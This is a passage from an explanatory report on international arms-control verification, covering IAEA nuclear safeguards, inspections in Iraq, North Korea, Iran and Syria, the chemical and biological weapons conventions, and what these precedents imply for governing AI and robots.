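There is a good argument for having an international organisation carry out inspections instead of having rivals inspect each other, but it holds only if both sides trust the inspectors to report cheating and keep quiet about everything else. That trust can be misplaced, as it was in Iraq, where the CIA got its own people into the inspection teams.

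The two papers make the importance of the technology itself seem more settled than it is. Coe and Vaynman credit the missile agreements of the 1970s to better spy satellites. In a paper published four years later, Vaynman and Volpe credited them mainly to changes in the rockets, citing a 1971 American intelligence estimate that described how military and space rockets had diverged. Both developments probably helped, but they suggest different remedies, since it is easier for governments to buy better sensors than to wait for two uses of a technology to diverge.

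### Too early or too late

Rabitz (2025), in *A theory of international technology regulation*, puts more weight on timing. When a technology is new, governments don't know how large its risks and benefits will be, and the few states that have it want different rules from the many that don't, so they usually settle for guidelines and declarations. These obstacles shrink as knowledge improves and the technology spreads, but by then industries, infrastructure and rules have developed around it, which Rabitz calls lock-in. Later treaties make the old rules binding without changing much of their content.

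Rabitz's example of a new technology is synthetic biology, the design or re-engineering of living things, for which states have produced mostly non-binding guidance. His example of a mature one is nuclear power, where he looks at safety. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, governments quickly adopted conventions on notification and emergency help, and in 1994 they adopted a general safety convention, but these conventions largely turned existing voluntary rules into law. Rabitz thinks stronger safety rules would have been possible without lock-in. Two illustrative cases can't establish that, since governments might have rejected international supervision of their reactors anyway.

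Both theories imply that governments may be worse off if they wait. Of the five technologies whose scores changed in Vaynman and Volpe's data, three (biological weapons, space systems and drones) moved into the dead zone. But the theories differ on the role of uncertainty. Vaynman and Volpe point out that states have also failed to control weapons they understood well, and that treaties can include flexible terms for an uncertain future. They expect military AI to remain hard to control even after its effects become clear, whereas Rabitz would expect binding agreements to become more feasible.

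A technology concentrated in a few countries may be easier to govern than Rabitz's theory implies, provided that the leading states want the same thing. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is an example, but Rabitz's nuclear case leaves out weapons. States agreed on this binding treaty with inspections in 1968, when only a few countries had the technology. The nuclear powers shared an interest in keeping other states from getting nuclear weapons, and they offered something in return. Rabitz does allow that states with different interests can reach ambitious agreements by trading concessions.

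### Where AI and robots fall

The first six placements below come from Vaynman and Volpe. The last two are inferences from their criteria.

| Technology | Distinguishability | Military integration | Civilian integration | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Low | Low | Low | Tested |
| Chemical | Low | Low | High | Tested |
| Biological, since 1953 | Low | Low | High | Tested |
| Drones, since 2006 | Low | High | High | Tested |
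| Semiconductors and high-performance computers | Low | High | High | Scored, but outside the test |
| AI | Low | High | High | Forecast |
| AI models for biological design | Low | Low | Moderate, rising | Inferred |
| General-purpose mobile robots | Low | Moderate, rising | Moderate, rising | Inferred |

Chemical and biological technology have identical scores, yet Vaynman and Volpe put only biology in the dead zone. The two variables therefore can't explain why the chemical treaty has inspectors and the biological one doesn't. This is partly because the scale has only two values. For instance, biological agents are harder to find than chemicals because they are microscopic, but both are scored "low".

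Vaynman and Volpe gave chips and computers poor scores, which seems to count against governing AI through compute. But they meant those scores only as a quick illustration and left chips and computers out of their test, partly because states had gained little from limiting them in the past. States could gain more from such limits if large AI systems become a shared danger.

Drones are the nearest precedent for robots. Before 2006, military drones were easy to recognise and had few civilian counterparts. Then cheap commercial models spread, and military and civilian drones became hard to tell apart. The same may happen with general-purpose robots, since a walking or wheeled robot that delivers parcels could also carry explosives. Heavy armed vehicles should remain easier to recognise. States discuss autonomous weapons in separate talks, where the software matters as much as the machine.

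Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges". Any sign of a system's military purpose is likely to lie deep in its code, and an inspector who reads that code may learn about the many other products and weapons that use it. This forecast concerns limits on military AI. A safety rule for all frontier models, whoever uses them, would not require inspectors to distinguish military from civilian uses, although inspectors would still see valuable secrets.

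Coe and Vaynman mention a similar solution for the 1920s and 1930s, when the great powers could have banned all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones. This would have removed the need to distinguish tractor factories from tank factories, but the economic cost would have been enormous. A total ban on advanced AI would also have a high economic cost, whereas a safety rule that didn't restrict most civilian uses would cost much less.

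### Can designers make the difference visible?

One objection to this pessimism is that people can redesign technologies. Military and civilian rockets became easier to tell apart within a decade, and the INF sensor let inspectors check one fact without seeing others. Developers might likewise build AI chips or data centres that prove compliance with a rule without revealing the models inside.

The reply to this objection is that the rockets diverged because of military and scientific needs, not because of arms negotiators. A visible difference also deters cheating only if it is hard to remove. Disguising a warship as a merchant vessel required major changes that made it a worse warship, but a developer can retrain or copy an AI model without altering anything a satellite could see. The objection is therefore stronger for chips, data centres and robot bodies than for software. It is also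 stronger for the disclosure of secrets than for detection, since the INF sensor protected secrets without making the missiles easier to tell apart from outside.

Vaynman and Volpe propose regulating behaviour instead of capabilities. For example, states would agree not to carry out certain kinds of attack, and would watch for the effects of such attacks instead of inspecting one another's systems. This avoids most of the detection and disclosure problems, but other states can respond only after the damage is done, which may be tolerable for a limited cyberattack but not for an engineered pandemic.

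## How do nuclear inspections work, and where have they fallen short?

Civil nuclear plants are easier to inspect than most dual-use sites because inspections expose few other military secrets and because a bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can weigh and sample. The IAEA's record is therefore close to a best case for international inspection.

### From a declaration to a conclusion

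Most states have a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA that covers all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Each state divides its nuclear industry into accounting areas, such as a plant or a storage hall, and reports what nuclear material enters, leaves and remains in each. It also gives the IAEA the design of every facility.

Inspectors check the operator's ledgers against the state's reports, then check both against the material itself. At a power reactor, this mostly means counting, because the fuel comes in separate assemblies. At a plant that handles powder, gas or liquid, inspectors weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to the Agency's laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria.

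Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it can't stop them. If the seal is intact and the cameras recorded nothing suspicious, inspectors can rely on their earlier measurements. The IAEA calls this "continuity of knowledge". The agency assumes that a cheating state would try to hide the removal of material. Its safeguards glossary lists possible tricks, including dummy fuel assemblies and material borrowed from another plant for the length of an inspection.

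Analysts in Vienna combine the results with satellite images and other information, and the secretariat reports its conclusions to the Board of Governors every year. If inspectors find a serious problem, the Board decides whether the state has broken its agreement.

### How much material, and how soon

The Agency plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material at which it can't rule out someone making a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), or 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. The figures allow for losses during manufacture, but smaller amounts aren't necessarily safe, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium.

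Inspectors also have to find a theft before the thief can finish a weapon. By the IAEA's estimates, turning highly enriched uranium metal into bomb components takes seven to ten days. Starting from pure uranium or plutonium compounds takes one to three weeks, from used reactor fuel one to three months, and from low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. The 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary set detection goals to match:

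- one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor
- three months for the same materials in used fuel
- one year for material that needs further enrichment or time in a reactor

The Agency can allow longer intervals in states where it has found no sign of hidden nuclear work.

### When the books don't balance

Accounting is less exact than it sounds. Take a plant that extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, with invented quantities. It starts the year with 20 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg and ships 790 kg, so its books show 30 kg. When the operator measures what is there, the result is 26 kg. The difference is the "material unaccounted for":

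(20 + 800 − 790) − 26 = 4 kg

This 4 kg discrepancy may be an innocent error. The IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of about 1% for such plants, which is roughly 8 kg here, or one significant quantity, so an honest operator's records would often be off by 4 kg in either direction.

The Agency usually limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. With a standard deviation of 8 kg, it could then raise the alarm only if the measured shortfall exceeded 1.645 × 8 = 13.2 kg. If someone had taken 8 kg, the measured shortfall would exceed that threshold only about 26% of the time. For a 90% chance of detection, they would have to take about 23 kg, nearly three significant quantities.

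In a plant handling 50 kg a year, the same 1% error is only half a kilogram, so a loss of 8 kg would be obvious. Accounting therefore becomes less sensitive as plants grow. More frequent stocktaking helps detect a sudden theft, but slow removals can stay within the error, which is one reason inspectors also need cameras, seals and automatic sensors. The 1% figure dates from the 1970s, and a well-run modern plant may do better.

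### What the Agency covers

By mid-2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, according to the IAEA. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) lists the Agency's 2025 figures as nearly 3,000 field verifications, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, more than 24,000 verified seals, nearly 1,000 samples and more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. Nuclear Engineering International reported that inspectors spent over 14,000 days at more than 1,300 sites in 2023, which averages about eleven days per site.

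Only a few hundred of the IAEA's roughly 2,500 staff are inspectors. Its regular budget is somewhat above €400 million a year, with more than a third spent on verification. Monitoring a single difficult country can use a noticeable share of these resources. In 2025 the agency put the cost of its additional monitoring in Iran at €10.4 million a year, almost half of it covered by voluntary contributions.

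The IAEA's conclusions vary widely in strength. For 2024 it drew conclusions for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. The Additional Protocol, a second agreement that gives inspectors wider access, accounts for much of the difference in strength. The breakdown below comes from Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025) and Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

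| Group | States | Conclusion for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation continuing | 61 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 31 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
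| India, Israel and Pakistan | 3 | Covers only the particular items under safeguards |
| The five recognised nuclear-weapon states | 5 | Covers only selected material at facilities they offered |
| States with little nuclear material and an outdated agreement | 15 | None |

For 92 states, then, the Agency vouched only for what the government had declared. Before the 1990s it did little more than that anywhere.

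### Iraq: hidden work next to inspected buildings

In the 1980s inspectors visited Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year. They checked the declared reactor fuel and found it all there. Iraqi scientists were working in other buildings at the centre, and at undeclared sites, to enrich uranium for a bomb. Inspectors had no routine right to enter those places, and Western intelligence services also missed most of the programme.

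After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the inspectors access to any site. The first leads, from US intelligence and an Iraqi defector, pointed to calutrons, large magnetic machines that separate uranium isotopes. The United States had used them for the Hiroshima bomb and later abandoned them. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying calutron parts away from a military site while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. In September the inspectors seized documents that described work on a weapon design.

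Even these inspectors missed a crash programme that Iraq began in August 1990 to make one bomb from its safeguarded reactor fuel. Iraq planned to remove the fuel between inspections. Visits every six months were too infrequent to catch this in time, because converting the fuel could take only weeks or a few months. The Gulf War stopped the plan, and inspectors learned of it only in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

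The Board responded in 1992 by confirming that the Agency could request a "special inspection" of an undeclared place, a right that already existed on paper. It also asked for earlier notice of new plants. States normally had to describe a new facility 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The new rule, known as modified Code 3.1, requires them to do so as soon as they decide to build.

### North Korea: evidence from the laboratory

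Inspectors had visited a Soviet-supplied research reactor in North Korea under a 1977 agreement, and they began inspecting the country's whole nuclear industry in 1992, when a comprehensive agreement took effect. North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples at the Yongbyon nuclear complex, and laboratory analysis contradicted this account.

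One part of the analysis used americium to estimate when the plutonium had been chemically separated. Plutonium contains some plutonium-241, which decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then builds up again. About 5% of the plutonium-241 has turned into americium after one year, and about 13% after three years. The samples from Yongbyon had different ages, which pointed to several operations between 1989 and 1991. The plutonium also didn't match the waste that was supposed to have come from the same operation.

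This time the inspectors found the first hard evidence that North Korea's declaration was false. American satellite pictures then showed two sites that appeared to hold undeclared waste, which could have revealed how much plutonium the country had made. In February 1993 the Agency requested a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but then suspended that decision for several years.

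Inspectors never established how much plutonium North Korea had. In 1994 it unloaded the fuel from its main reactor without letting them take the measurements they needed, which destroyed much of the evidence about the reactor's past. Under a deal with the United States later that year, inspectors confirmed a freeze at Yongbyon but didn't find the secret uranium enrichment programme that North Korea later revealed. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006.

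### The Additional Protocol

Iraq had shown that a state's nuclear records could be correct but incomplete. In 1993 the IAEA started a reform called Programme 93+2, which separated the measures the agency could take under existing agreements from those that needed new consent. The first group included sampling for traces of nuclear material at declared facilities. The second group became the Model Additional Protocol of 1997.

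A state that adopts the protocol must report to the Agency not only its nuclear material but also its uranium mines, enrichment research that involves no nuclear material, the manufacture of centrifuge parts and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit many of these places at short notice, usually 24 hours, to check that nothing is missing from the declaration. They can also take environmental samples there, which are useful because uranium work leaves microscopic particles that are hard to clean away.

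A state must consent to the protocol because it is a separate treaty. A comprehensive agreement requires a state to declare all its nuclear material, but it gives inspectors few routine rights in workshops without nuclear material. The Board can approve a protocol and urge a government to sign it, but it can't impose one. By mid-2025, 144 states had protocols in force.

Governments have some incentive to join, because the Agency can reduce some routine inspections in a state once it concludes that all of the state's material is in peaceful use. It drew the first such conclusion in 1999. Since the early 2000s it has also designed a separate inspection plan for each state, based on how that state could acquire material for a bomb. In tracing the development of safeguards, Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) treat 1991 as the dividing line between the older system and these approaches.

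### Iran: from disclosure to lost access

An opposition group, rather than inspectors working under the reforms, exposed Iran's secret programme in 2002. It named an enrichment plant under construction at Natanz and a heavy-water project near Arak. Iran had not accepted modified Code 3.1 at the time, so it could argue that notice of the Natanz plant was not yet due.

Once inside Iran, inspectors found particles of enriched uranium at a Tehran workshop, Kalaye Electric, even though Iran had delayed sampling for months and renovated the building. Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium there, which it should have declared. It signed the Additional Protocol in December 2003 and applied it voluntarily until February 2006, but never ratified it. In 2009 Iran told the Agency about another enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow. Western intelligence services had already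 been watching the site, and the United States, Britain and France revealed it a few days later.

Iran's 2015 deal with six world powers limited enrichment to 3.67% and the stock of enriched uranium gas to 300 kg. Iran also resumed applying the protocol and let inspectors monitor the workshops that made its centrifuges. The inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits, but the United States left the deal in 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits openly the next year.

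Short-notice access led to another discovery after inspectors visited three places Iran had never declared, Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad, in 2019 and 2020. The IAEA reported man-made uranium particles at each. The inspectors' samples provided the physical evidence, but their visit to Turquzabad followed a public accusation by Israel. The IAEA found Iran's explanations inadequate.

In February 2021 Iran stopped applying both the Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1. Inspectors could still visit declared enrichment plants, where they saw the stock of 60% enriched uranium grow. By June 2025 it had reached 440.9 kg, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), and inspectors had directly verified all but 8 kg. That amount contains up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

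On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement over the undeclared sites. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The Agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Under an agreement signed in Cairo that September, Iran let inspectors into almost all the undamaged facilities in Tehran, according to the IAEA (2025), but not into the bombed ones. Iran ended the agreement in November, after the Board passed another critical resolution. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, and all inspections stopped.

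Inspectors returned to Iran in June 2026, but only to the Bushehr power plant. An interim accord between the United States and Iran that month seemed to promise wider access. Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, reported that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, thought the accord required access, while an Iranian deputy foreign minister said Iran had no plans to grant it. According to the UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2026), Iran allowed no inspections in the reporting period before the IAEA Board's September meeting. Inspectors visited Bushehr again in mid-September.

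According to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), Iran says normal inspections are impossible while the United States threatens to attack its nuclear facilities. Iran also worries that others could misuse confidential information. These fears may be partly sincere, since an inspection report on surviving uranium could help an attacker choose targets. They also give Iran a convenient reason to hide the uranium. The IAEA maintains that Iran's agreement remains in force and that Iran can't suspend it.

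*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported in November that four Western governments had accused Iran of "stonewalling" and that Grossi said there was no technical obstacle to access. In early December, Iran's nuclear chief said the country had no IAEA inspectors, according to *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026), published by the Iranian state outlet PressTV.

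The Agency should normally check highly enriched uranium every month, so by then it had missed about seventeen checks in a row. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* says the 60% stock probably survived the 2025 strikes, but the IAEA can't say how much is left or where it is. Satellite images showed regular traffic near the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the stock. The Agency also doesn't know the exact location of a fourth enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran first told it about the plant in June 2025, and inspectors had to cancel their first visit because the bombing began on the day they were due to go. Under modified Code 3.1, Iran would have had to report the plant when it decided to build it.

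### Do inspections restrain states that want the bomb?

Supporters of safeguards argue that the risk of detection deters cheating. Sceptics reply that inspections succeed only in states with little wish to cheat. In its glossary, the IAEA expects a significant deterrent effect but calls it "essentially non-quantifiable".

The known cases of cheating mostly support the sceptics, because outsiders, not inspectors, supplied the first evidence in Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria. Libya's centrifuge programme came to light through intelligence on the Khan smuggling network, and Israel bombed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007 before inspectors knew of it. North Korea is the clear exception. Inspectors found the first evidence there, but the country still built nuclear weapons.

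However, the way these states cheated suggests that safeguards constrained them. No state is known to have secretly built a bomb from material under comprehensive safeguards. Iraq spent years trying to enrich uranium with calutrons while its safeguarded reactor fuel sat in storage, and turned to that fuel only after invading Kuwait. North Korea separated its first plutonium before its comprehensive agreement took effect. Accounting seems to have closed the easiest route to a bomb and pushed these governments towards slower, more expensive ones, though some may have preferred secret plants for other reasons, such as wanting more than one bomb.

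Detection also does little if no one acts on it effectively. Inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration thirteen years before its first test, and they measured Iran's 60% stock while it grew. In March 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq. This was correct, but the United States and its allies invaded that month anyway. These are failures of the safeguards system in a broad sense, because governments are supposed to respond to inspectors' reports, but better instruments would not have prevented them.

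The sceptics have a stronger argument about consent. States choose whether to accept the Additional Protocol, and those that do are probably less likely to want a bomb, so the Agency has the best information about the states it least needs to check. A clean record among the 75 states for which it has drawn its strongest conclusion is therefore weak evidence of how well inspections would work against a state determined to cheat.

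Iran provides a better comparison because inspectors gained and lost the same powers there within a few years. With the wider powers, they could visit undeclared sites and keep track of centrifuge production. After losing those powers, they lost count of the centrifuges in 2021, four years before the first strikes. The comparison shows that the powers gave inspectors information they couldn't get otherwise, and that Iran could withdraw those powers without leaving the treaty. It can't show how much the powers restrained Iran, because Iran's willingness to cooperate changed at the same time.

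## What difference did inspectors make to the bans on chemical and biological weapons?

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 each ban a whole class of weapon that governments can make with civilian science, and almost every state belongs to both. Only the chemical ban has an organisation with inspectors, the OPCW. If inspectors make a difference, it should show in the two treaties' records.

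### A ban based on purpose

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any toxic chemical or precursor is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or policing, and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. A water company may own tonnes of chlorine, but chlorine in a barrel bomb is a chemical weapon. The rule also covers any new poison as soon as a chemist invents it. The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar rule for germs and toxins.

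Inspectors can't observe intentions, so the chemical treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, that determine what companies must report and which plants inspectors may routinely visit. The thresholds below are annual amounts.

| Category | Examples | Declare above | Routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: few peaceful uses | Sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin | 100 g for medicine or research; any amount for testing protective equipment | All declared facilities |
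| Schedule 2: some peaceful uses | Thiodiglycol | 1 kg to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg to 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3: large industrial uses | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Many solvents and plastics ingredients | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

A dye maker that uses more than 1 tonne of thiodiglycol a year must declare it, but inspectors don't routinely visit unless the plant uses more than 10 tonnes. A country may hold no more than 1 tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total.

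Companies report to their own government, which passes the figures to the OPCW. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025) describes how Britain collects returns from companies, universities and public bodies. Many governments lack the laws to do this fully. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025), 62 of the 193 member states had only partial legislation or none.

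### Inspecting a plant without taking its secrets

A government gets 48 hours' notice of a routine inspection at a Schedule 2 plant and five days' notice at a Schedule 3 plant. Inspectors compare production records with the declaration, tour the plant and look for equipment that doesn't fit its stated purpose. They may also take samples.

Managed access protects trade secrets by letting hosts limit what inspectors see, as long as inspectors can still check compliance. Staff may cover control panels, log off computers and put away unrelated papers. In some inspections, they may ask inspectors to choose a few rooms at random instead of searching them all. Inspectors can also set their analysis equipment to compare a sample with a library of known chemicals and report only the matches, so a company's new pesticide stays secret. A host that withholds access must make every reasonable effort to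 offer other evidence of compliance.

Equipment that reports only known chemicals solves much of the disclosure problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, but it will miss a new nerve agent, even though the general purpose criterion bans such agents.

The OPCW had carried out 3,000 industry inspections by August 2015, according to Diplomat Magazine (2015). The OPCW planned 200 for 2025, six of them with sampling and analysis, and aims to return to its pre-pandemic target of 241 in 2027. States had declared more than 5,300 industrial sites by 2013. If the number of sites is similar today, 200 inspections cover about 4% of sites each year.

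There is no public record of a routine industry inspection uncovering a weapons programme. This may mean that inspections deter companies and governments from misusing declared plants, or that few want to. It is weak evidence about undeclared plants, which routine inspectors don't visit.

### The inspection no one has requested

The Convention provides challenge inspections for undeclared sites. Any member can request one anywhere on another member's territory, and the target can't refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop a request it considers frivolous or abusive, but only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters majority. The target can negotiate the boundary of the site and use managed access. Up to 108 hours may pass between the team's arrival in the country and its entry to the site, although inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving in the meantime.

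No government is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Convention took effect in 1997. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the three governments should have requested an inspection instead.

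Governments have several reasons not to request an inspection of another country. A request may reveal what their spies know, the target may retaliate with a request of its own, and a team that finds nothing will appear to clear the suspect. Governments also have milder options. In 2025, for example, Benin, Chad and Mauritania used the OPCW's Executive Council to ask Sudan to clarify allegations that it had used chemical weapons. The OPCW's staff can't open such a case themselves.

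The threat of a challenge inspection may still deter some cheating. But a government planning to cheat can see that no one has requested one in 29 years.

### What happened to the stockpiles

Eight states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical warfare agents, and the OPCW had verified the destruction of all of it by July 2023. India's national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, NACWC, reports that 14 states declared 97 production facilities. They destroyed 74 of these and converted the other 23 to peaceful use.

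Much of this might have happened without inspectors. Russia and the United States held more than nine tenths of the declared stockpile, and both had started to give up chemical weapons before the Convention existed. The US Congress ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985. In 1990 the two governments agreed to stop production and cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each, though the agreement never took effect. Compared with that plan, the Convention removed the last 10,000 tonnes and brought in other countries. Inspectors probably made it easier for the two countries to destroy the rest, because each could confirm that the other was doing the same.

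The verified total covers only what governments declared. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017, and the next year someone used a Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, to poison a former Russian spy in England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. In February 2026 five European governments accused Russia of killing the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a chemical weapon, according to *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, a topic page from the Washington think tank FDD.

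Alistair Hay, a toxicologist at the University of Leeds, told Chemistry World that chemical weapons were now very unlikely to be used in a major war between states. The war in Ukraine has weakened that prediction. Laboratories working for the OPCW found the tear gas CS in grenades and soil that Ukrainian investigators had collected near the front. The Convention allows police to use tear gas but bans it as a method of warfare. Members must declare their riot-control agents but don't have to accept routine inspections of them.

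### Syria: false declarations and hidden bombs

Syria joined the Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It joined under Russian and American pressure and to avoid air strikes, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). The government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships took them out of the country in 2014, during a civil war, and other states destroyed them. Inspectors confirmed the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities.

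Syria's declaration was false, and inspectors soon found evidence of this, such as traces of nerve agents at places where the government had declared none. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) counts 26 problems with the declaration since 2014, of which Syria had resolved only seven by May 2026.

The attacks also continued. UN and OPCW investigators concluded that government forces had used sarin and chlorine barrel bombs in attacks that killed or injured thousands, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*. Syria and its ally Russia denied this. Destroying the declared stockpile could not have prevented the chlorine attacks, because chlorine is an ordinary industrial chemical that isn't listed in the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules.

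After a Russian veto ended a joint investigation with the UN, OPCW members created their own team to identify attackers. In 2020 the team found that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the village of Latamenah in March 2017. The Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved and to correct its declaration. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the member states suspended its rights to vote, to stand for election to the Council and to hold office in the OPCW. Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) reports that this was the first time they had punished a member this way.

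Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities let inspectors in. The old government had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW now has information about more than 100 others that may have had a role in the programme. By May 2026 inspectors had visited more than 20 places, interviewed former weapons scientists and collected dozens of boxes of documents. They had also found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. The new government is cooperating but has not been able to secure everything. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the army opened an investigation.

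In July 2026 the Council restored Syria's rights by consensus. Abdulghany, a Syrian human rights advocate, notes in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights in the Organisation for the Prohibition* that 67 states sponsored the decision. Syria had not met the conditions set in 2021, but in November 2025 the member states had allowed the Council to take partial progress into account. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). In November the Syrian state news agency reported the destruction of a first chemical missile in Shatta's *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (2026).

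The Assad government hid weapons from inspectors for more than ten years, although they never accepted its declaration. The OPCW's statement that the government tried "continuously but unsuccessfully" to mislead it is therefore only partly true. Libya also declared a stockpile after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004, but its hidden mustard-gas shells were revealed only after Muammar Gaddafi's fall in 2011. In both countries, inspectors removed large declared stocks but could not reach the rest until the government changed.

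### Why the biological ban has no inspectors

In 1968 Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons because talks on chemical weapons had stalled. President Nixon renounced American biological weapons the next year. His advisers considered these weapons slow and unpredictable, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Undetected cheating therefore seemed less dangerous than it would have been with nuclear missiles. Inspections also looked impractical, and the Soviet Union opposed them on its territory.

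Under the resulting treaty, a member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. Without a neutral investigator, accusations tend to remain unresolved. In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of spreading a crop pest from an aircraft, and in 2022 Russia accused it of running weapons laboratories in Ukraine. The United States denied both charges, and the members couldn't agree on a finding in either case. Since 1987 members have also agreed to exchange yearly reports on their laboratories and disease outbreaks, but many don't send them and no one checks those that arrive.

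### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its own weapons programme. In the 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of apparently civilian institutes that worked on anthrax, plague and other diseases. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a weapons accident, but it had no right to send inspectors, and some American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. People inside the Soviet biological weapons programme eventually provided proof, beginning with Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

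A visit in January 1991 suggests that trained inspectors could have recognised the Soviet biological weapons programme. British and American experts went to four Biopreparat sites by agreement with the Soviet government. They saw equipment for testing germs in aerosols and left convinced that the programme was offensive, although their hosts denied it and blocked some of their questions. However, Pasechnik had already told Western governments which institutes to look at.

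### The protocol that failed

From 1995, member states negotiated a protocol to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention. The chairman's 2001 draft would have required states to declare certain laboratories, including some that worked on defence against biological weapons. A new organisation would have visited some declared sites at random and investigated suspected violations on request.

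The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued mainly that the measures wouldn't catch a determined cheater, since a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine laboratory, and that visits could expose defence work and companies' confidential information. In Coe and Vaynman's model, inspections can be both too weak and too intrusive, as when each visit adds little chance of detection but reveals valuable secrets.

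Supporters, including many European governments, replied that no inspection system is certain to catch cheating, but that even imperfect visits would make cheating riskier and more expensive. They added that American negotiators had pushed for weaker visits. Two months after the rejection, *The New York Times* revealed secret American biodefence projects, in one of which researchers had built a small germ-production plant to learn how easily terrorists could do the same. The protocol might have exposed such work, so the objection about secrets had some basis.

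Members returned to the question of compliance in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the Convention. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the ban with an AI verification system. When the working group met in Geneva in December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told it that there was still no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times (*UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that new measures must cover threats to agriculture and equipment as well as risks from AI.

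### Was it the inspectors?

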